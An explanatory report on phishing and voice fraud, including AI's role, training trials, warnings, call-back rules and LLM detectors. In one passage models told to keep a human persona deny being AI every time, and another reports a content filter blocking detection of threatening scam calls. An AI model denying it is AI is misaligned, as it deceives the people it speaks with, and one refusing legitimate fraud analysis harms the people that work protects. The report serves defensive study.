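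The same problem affects surveys of companies. In September 2026, *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) reported a Gartner survey of security chiefs. The headline is based on the finding that 41 per cent had seen social engineering attempts involving a phone call to an employee in the past year, while 36 per cent had seen attempts involving a video call. As worded, these figures would include an ordinary human caller like the one at Odido. They also include any company that saw even one attempt in the year, however clumsy. Email attacks remained more common, with 79 per cent reporting at least one phishing incident.

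Reports of the August 2026 attacks on investment firms have a similar gap. Within a few days, callers tried to trick employees at some of Wall Street's largest hedge funds and several private equity firms into giving them access. Headlines attributed the calls to AI. *How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (Randall, 2026) does the same, but cites no recording or technical finding from the attacks. Much of its evidence on voice attacks in general comes from a survey by Mutare, which sells protection against unwanted calls. AI may well have helped the attackers reach so many firms at once, but a team of human callers could also have phoned a few dozen firms in a week. The criminal group Scattered Spider had used the same kind of call successfully for years.

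### Has AI changed the attacks?

The Odido breach is the best example for the view that the old methods are still enough. The security researcher Troy Hunt summed it up as "No AI, just a telephone and an old-school phishing page". *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data* (Whittaker, 2026) lists similar breaches at Google, Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral. Whittaker, who has covered these groups for years and heard from some of them directly, writes that the best voice-phishing hackers don't use AI, though it may make it easier for beginners to start. Hackers who pride themselves on their skill might not admit to using AI, but the recording of the Odido caller supports his claim.

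Prices help explain why such attackers would manage without AI. Criminals who break into companies often sell the access to others, and Verizon found that an ordinary account sold for about $700 and an administrator's for about $1,300. At $34.55 an hour, the American wage Heiding and colleagues used in their email model, a caller could spend 20 hours getting into one ordinary account and still break even, since the calls would cost $691. The caller's wage hardly matters to a group that demands €1 million from a single victim, and such a group would gain far more from a slightly more persuasive caller than from a cheaper one.

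Verizon's evidence on malicious software also suggests that attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster. Attackers who used AI typically did so for 15 different techniques, and a few did so for 40 or 50, but less than 2.5 per cent of the AI-assisted malicious software that Verizon examined used a rare technique. OpenAI's remark about old playbooks describes the same pattern. The compound workers fit it too, since they used a chatbot to polish messages that their scripts already told them to send.

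The opposing case is strongest for fraud that requires a lot of conversation. A compound worker who speaks only Chinese can now use AI to write fluent Portuguese to people in Brazil, whom he couldn't have deceived before. This matters even if he is no more persuasive than a Brazilian fraudster. The effect is a larger number of ordinary attempts, so it is hard to see in the cases that make the news. The FBI's total would include the victims of these attempts, but probably not as victims of AI.

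Settling the matter would take a record of similar attacks with and without AI, which neither side has. Reported losses rose by 26 per cent in 2025, but this growth can't replace such a record, because the amount people invest online, their willingness to report fraud and the number of scammers may have changed too. The data are also old for a technology that changes this fast. Verizon's incidents end in October 2025, and Gressel and colleagues did their last interviews that year.

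The Odido hack suggests why skilled attackers may turn to AI voices even if their human callers are better. The attackers needed a caller who could pass for a Dutch colleague, and the police have now broadcast that person's voice to the country. Investigators also think the perpetrators have talked about the hack online or among friends. ShinyHunters calls the wanted man "our employee" and has offered to pay for a criminal lawyer, according to Hart van Nederland's *Odido-hackers dreigen met nieuwe aanval na vrijgeven stem verdachte* (2026). With a synthetic voice, the police would have no caller to recognise, and the group would no longer have to recruit a native speaker in every country it attacks.

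## Trials of training, warnings and verification rules

A day after Odido warned its employees about a possible scam, a caller deceived one of them. A warning protects people only if they recognise the lie. An organisation can also make requests harder to grant, so that even a convincing liar fails. Trials of phishing training are the best test of how well people can learn to recognise a lie.

### Two large trials of phishing training

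Many organisations send their staff simulated phishing emails and show anyone who falls for one a page about spotting fakes. This is called embedded training, and it assumes that people learn best just after a mistake.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) tested phishing training at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, 14,733 randomly chosen employees each received eight simulated phishing emails among their ordinary mail. A random half saw a training page if they fell for one, and the other half saw none.

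The half with training did worse, clicking 3,593 times against 3,087 for the others. They also went further more often, for example by entering a password (2,730 times against 2,155). In a questionnaire afterwards, 43 per cent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent chose "the company is protecting me from bad emails". Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people asked to fill in the questionnaire completed it, but the difference in clicks is too large to put down to chance.

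*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, for eight months in 2023. The trial randomly assigned them to five groups. People in the control group who clicked on a simulated phishing email saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just clicked on. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the trained groups.

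The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 per cent. By the end of the trial, 56 per cent of the staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had resisted the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth.

The training may have helped the people who received it even though the average gain was small, because only people who click see the page. About 10 per cent of staff had clicked after one month and 56 per cent after eight. If that share rose steadily in between, only about a quarter of the emails went to someone who had already clicked. The page would have had to cut these people's click rate by six or seven percentage points to produce the whole gap between the groups. That would be a worthwhile effect on them,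 but the organisation would still be almost as exposed as before.

The advice probably wasn't what helped them, since more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds and people completed only 24 per cent of them. Finding out that they had been caught may have been enough. In a smaller follow-up by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), training produced small improvements, but according to Ho and colleagues, people who got only an email warning them of consequences did just as well.

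People who completed an interactive session at San Diego had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a phishing link later than people who received one and didn't finish it. This may be because more careful people are more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people would also finish the static pages, yet those who did were no better at avoiding phishing afterwards. But people completed the general interactive training only half as often as the general static page, so finishing it may be a stronger sign that someone is careful.

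Compulsory training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Every employee at San Diego had to take a yearly security course, and those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue.

### Why other studies find gains

Most earlier studies found that training works. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training and measured the effect as d, the gap in standard deviations between trained and untrained people. A d of 1 means that the average trained person does better than about 84 per cent of untrained people. The overall d was 0.75, which is large for a training programme.

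Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* reports a larger effect of training on knowledge and attitudes (d = 1.02) than on behaviour (d = 0.36, 95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.80). Some of the behaviour studies relied on self-reports. Prümmer and colleagues' conclusion that current training is unable to change behaviour goes too far, since the interval is consistent with a large benefit as well as none. Ho and colleagues' result converts to a d of about 0.06, which is within the interval and close to no effect.

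The benefits of training can also fade quickly. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level after four or five months, and one in which the gain disappeared after a month. The Twente leaflets seemed to stop working within two weeks. Studies that test people straight after a lesson therefore measure its effect when it is strongest. In *ShieldUp!* (2025), people who played a game about online scams became better at recognising five scam scenarios than people who got general advice or nothing. They also became warier of some genuine offers, such as cashback, though the researchers concluded that this didn't last. The test resembled the game and the players knew they were being tested, and training tends to look effective under those conditions.

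Many studies also lack an untrained comparison group. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year and compared the companies' results with an industry average. It reports that employees who failed a test and completed follow-up training were 70 per cent less likely to repeat the mistake. But most people who click on one email don't click on the next one anyway, as 80 per cent didn't in the university data that Hydari and colleagues analysed. The order of the emails can also mislead, because switching from San Diego's vacation email to its password email would cut a hospital's click rate from 31 to 2 per cent even if staff had learned nothing.

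Hydari and colleagues found signs that the content of the training page matters. People who had clicked on one test email were more likely to click on a later one. This extra risk largely disappeared after pages that explained how the email had worked on people's emotions or urged them to report such messages, but it grew slightly after pages that marked the email's suspicious details. Each of the 17 test emails had its own page, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the page from the effect of the email. People who engaged with the page were also more likely to click again than people who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suspect that failing a test without consequences emboldens people, much as the training page at the company in Lain's study seems to have reassured employees.

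### Warnings on the email, and reports from staff

Lain and colleagues also tested warnings at the top of the simulated emails. A third of employees saw a short warning, a third saw one that listed what was suspicious about the email, and a third saw none. The table shows the results as approximate shares of all the emails sent to each group.

| Group | Clicked | Went further, such as entering a password |
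|---|---|---|
| No warning | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Short warning | 3.6% | 2.5% |
| Detailed warning | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| No training page | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Training page | 6.1% | 4.6% |

The warnings cut clicks by about two-thirds, and the extra detail made no reliable difference. The warnings likely worked in part because they interrupt people as they read, whereas people have to remember training weeks later, when they may be clearing their inboxes out of habit.

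Two-thirds is probably the best case, though, because the company put warnings only on its simulated phishing, so every warning was correct. A real filter would also mark some genuine emails, and since phishing is rare, most of its warnings could be wrong. People would learn to ignore them, as Lain and colleagues acknowledge.

Employees also helped to protect one another by reporting suspicious emails through a button the company had added, and the number of reports held up for all 15 months. About 10 per cent of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. From these rates, Lain and colleagues estimate that a phishing email sent to 100 people would bring between 8 and 25 reports, with at least one in the first five minutes "with high probability". The chance of a report that early is about 93 per cent if there are 25 reports, but only 57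 per cent if there are 8.

About 68 per cent of the reports were correct. Software filtered out enough of the rest that the IT department had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails.

Employee reporting needs only one person to spot the lie, so it suits mass emails. A caller who speaks to one employee at a time gives nobody else a chance to notice. Reporting deserves more attention than it gets in phishing tests. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that recommends measuring reports and leaked passwords as well as clicks.

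### Checks that a good liar can't talk past

When the woman on the furniture company's help desk calls back on the number in the staff directory, she doesn't have to judge the caller's honesty, however good his story is. She does the same for everyone, so she isn't accusing him of anything.

The evidence for calling back comes mostly from attacks that it would have stopped, such as those on Odido and Arup. These cases don't show how reliably staff would make the call. A rule that people routinely break offers little protection, as when Hofling's nurses accepted telephone orders against the rules, so a call-back rule will fail if managers expect to be exempt. The role-play by Figueiredo and colleagues is more encouraging, because the automated caller hung up on the secretaries who put it off.

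An attacker can try to get around the rule by saying he has lost his phone. The help desk then needs another channel that he doesn't control, such as calling the employee's manager, again on a number from the directory, to confirm the caller's identity.

*CallShield* (2026) describes a way to build the check into the call. Two people who trust each other exchange a secret key beforehand. During a call, the caller's phone uses the key to hide a signal in the sound of the caller's voice, and the other phone checks it. Because call audio is noisy, the system includes a way to handle errors. A cloned voice would fail the check because the attacker lacks the key. But a company would have to give keys to everyone who might call, and a locked-out employee may have lost the phone that holds the key.

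A second approver makes a fraudster deceive two people instead of one, but how much this helps depends on whether the approver really checks. Suppose a clerk misses 20 per cent of forged invoices. If the approver is just as careful and judges each invoice independently, 4 per cent get through. If she trusts the clerk and stops only one in ten of the forgeries that reach her, 18 per cent do. A second person often doesn't check, as Delaloye and colleagues' hospital teams showed. An approver who phones the supplier adds much more protection than one who reads the same invoice.

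Some login methods make a stolen password useless. A one-time code offers limited protection because an employee can read it out or type it into a false page, as at Odido. A hardware security key gives the employee nothing to read out, and its response is tied to the web address the browser is visiting, so a response made for a false site doesn't work on the real one. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct site offers some of the same protection, unless the employee copies the password into a false site by hand. Ho and colleagues recommend security keys and password managers over more training and say that they protect strongly against certain kinds of phishing, though their trial didn't test either.

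These methods don't help with a forged invoice or a false investment platform, where the victim doesn't log in to any system that matters to the employer. Companies also have to require them. *The gap was not the awareness* (Sataua, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly one in four security professionals said multi-factor authentication was optional at their company.

Stronger logins make the help desk a more attractive target, because an agent who can replace a lost key can be tricked into replacing it for an impostor. At Clorox, the same caller obtained both a password and a reset of the second proof of identity. A company could forbid any one agent from changing both, or require staff with powerful accounts to appear in person or on a call that their manager joins. Even an agent who fully believed an impostor would then be unable to give him what he wanted. The support for these limits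 comes from attacks like Clorox's and from this reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a trial, but the limits don't depend on how alert anyone is.

### Software that reads the messages

Software can check every email, while people may miss some when they are tired or busy. In their study of AI-written spear phishing, Heiding and colleagues also used an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to detect suspicious emails. It caught 97.25 per cent of the phishing emails with no false alarms.

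The preprint *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) shows why this result is weak evidence of performance on an ordinary inbox. Only 18 of the 381 emails in the test were genuine, so a model that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of genuine emails would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of them. AI models had written 301 of the 363 phishing emails to the researchers' instructions, and Claude caught all 301. The ten it missed were all among the 53 everyday phishing messages taken from online databases. Claude also often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, but the address wouldn't reveal an attacker who has taken over a colleague's account.

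*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) used a more realistic mix, in which about 5 per cent of the emails were phishing. The table shows the share of genuine emails that each model wrongly flagged.

| Language of the emails | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.4% | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| Chinese | 17.1% | 14.1% | 44.7% |
| Hindi | 24.7% | 14.1% | 41.2% |
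| Bangla | 30.6% | 12.9% | 44.1% |

In English, Claude Sonnet 4 classified 97.2 per cent of the emails correctly, but a third of those it flagged were genuine, as were two-thirds of those GPT-4o flagged. Claude flagged genuine emails about 13 times as often in Bangla as in English. The scores are consistent with a test of as few as 9 phishing emails and 170 genuine ones, so the catch rates of 89 to 100 per cent are very rough. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Attackers can also adapt their emails to a detector, which worked 10 to 40 per cent of the time when the researchers tried it.

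### Software that follows the conversation

A phone call leaves less time for a warning, which is useless once the target has read out the code. Townsend (2026) reports in *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation* that companies are buying tools that monitor conversations as they happen because the evidence for training is weak.

The research behind such tools is at an early stage. Lee and colleagues want software to predict, each time the caller speaks, whether the call will end in harm, while raising few false alarms. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) found that software could make useful predictions before a call ended. But the software learned mainly from scripted dialogues in synthetic speech, which lacked the interruptions and poor connections of real calls. The study also didn't measure how quickly the software detected fraud once it began.

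Safety filters can stop an LLM from detecting scam calls. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) tested an LLM on 100 Turkish calls. The model classified transcripts almost perfectly but did worse with the recordings, mainly because its content filter blocked calls with swearing, threats or someone posing as the police, which are the calls that most need checking.

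For video calls like Arup's, Fraunhofer's *A real time warning system for fake videoconferences* describes software that shows participants how likely it is that they are looking at a deepfake. Detection is difficult because compression removes many of the traces that older detectors relied on, and blurred backgrounds and changes of light can look like signs of forgery.

Romance-baiting defeats filters because each message looks harmless, which is the opposite of why the Turkish calls did. Gressel and colleagues had an LLM write 250 week-long conversations that followed scammers' methods, and three experts checked a sample of them. They ran every message through content filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. Meta's filter flagged 97.6 per cent of a separate set of tax scams, in which the scammer threatens the target, but none of the filters correctly flagged a romance-baiting conversation.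 OpenAI's flagged 18.8 per cent, always for the wrong reason, such as classifying a friendly remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

Making such a filter stricter wouldn't help much. Conversations in this test had roughly 280 messages each, so a filter that wrongly flagged only one message in 1,300 or so would still flag 18.8 per cent of friendly conversations. At one in 100, it would flag 94 per cent of friendly week-long conversations.

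Gressel and colleagues therefore suggest checking the whole conversation for a pattern such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. This is a better idea, but according to their interviews, the compounds hand the victim to a specialist before the serious requests for money, so the company whose AI wrote the friendly messages may never see the rest. A dating app or messaging service could see both parts only by reading its users' private conversations.

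Targets can't find out whether they are talking to an AI by asking, either. When Gressel and colleagues told three leading models to keep up a human persona and then asked whether they were AI, the models denied it every time. The researchers propose setting the other party a task that people still do better than machines, but any such task will soon stop working as a test.

### What the defences cost

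Suppose the furniture company's help desk resets 400 passwords a year, and calling back to check each request adds three minutes for the agent and three for the locked-out employee. That takes 40 hours a year, or £800 at £20 an hour, so the rule pays for itself if it prevents one £20,000 fraud every 25 years. Delays can do more harm in a hospital, where a doctor who can't log in may have a patient waiting, so a sensible rule there needs a fast route for emergencies that is just as hard for an attacker to exploit.

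Monitoring reduces privacy as well as causing false alarms, since the software has to process what both people say. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes removing personal details from calls before an LLM analyzes the calls. It also notes that LLM detectors can be slow to reach an accurate verdict and tend to miss scams, so a company could reduce its employees' privacy and still lose money to a scam.

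Tests and training also have drawbacks. At the company Lain studied, a simulated message from the chief executive caused so much confusion that the company cancelled it. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which phishing exercises increased stress and made employees less confident in their ability to cope, although staff who volunteered for interviews mostly liked the exercises.

Training also shifts blame onto staff. UC San Diego urges its staff to "Be a Human Firewall", which implies that a person who clicks has failed at her job. But 56 per cent of staff at the hospital Ho and colleagues studied clicked within eight months, so punishing everyone who clicked would soon have meant punishing most of the staff. The hospital promised that the results wouldn't affect anyone's employment.

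Punishing employees who fall for phishing could also deprive an organisation of its earliest warnings. At the company in Lain's study, 6 per cent of the employees who fell for a simulated email and saw no training page reported it immediately after realising their mistake. In a real attack, those employees could tell the security team which password to change before the attacker used it, but they would also have the most to lose by speaking up if mistakes were punished.
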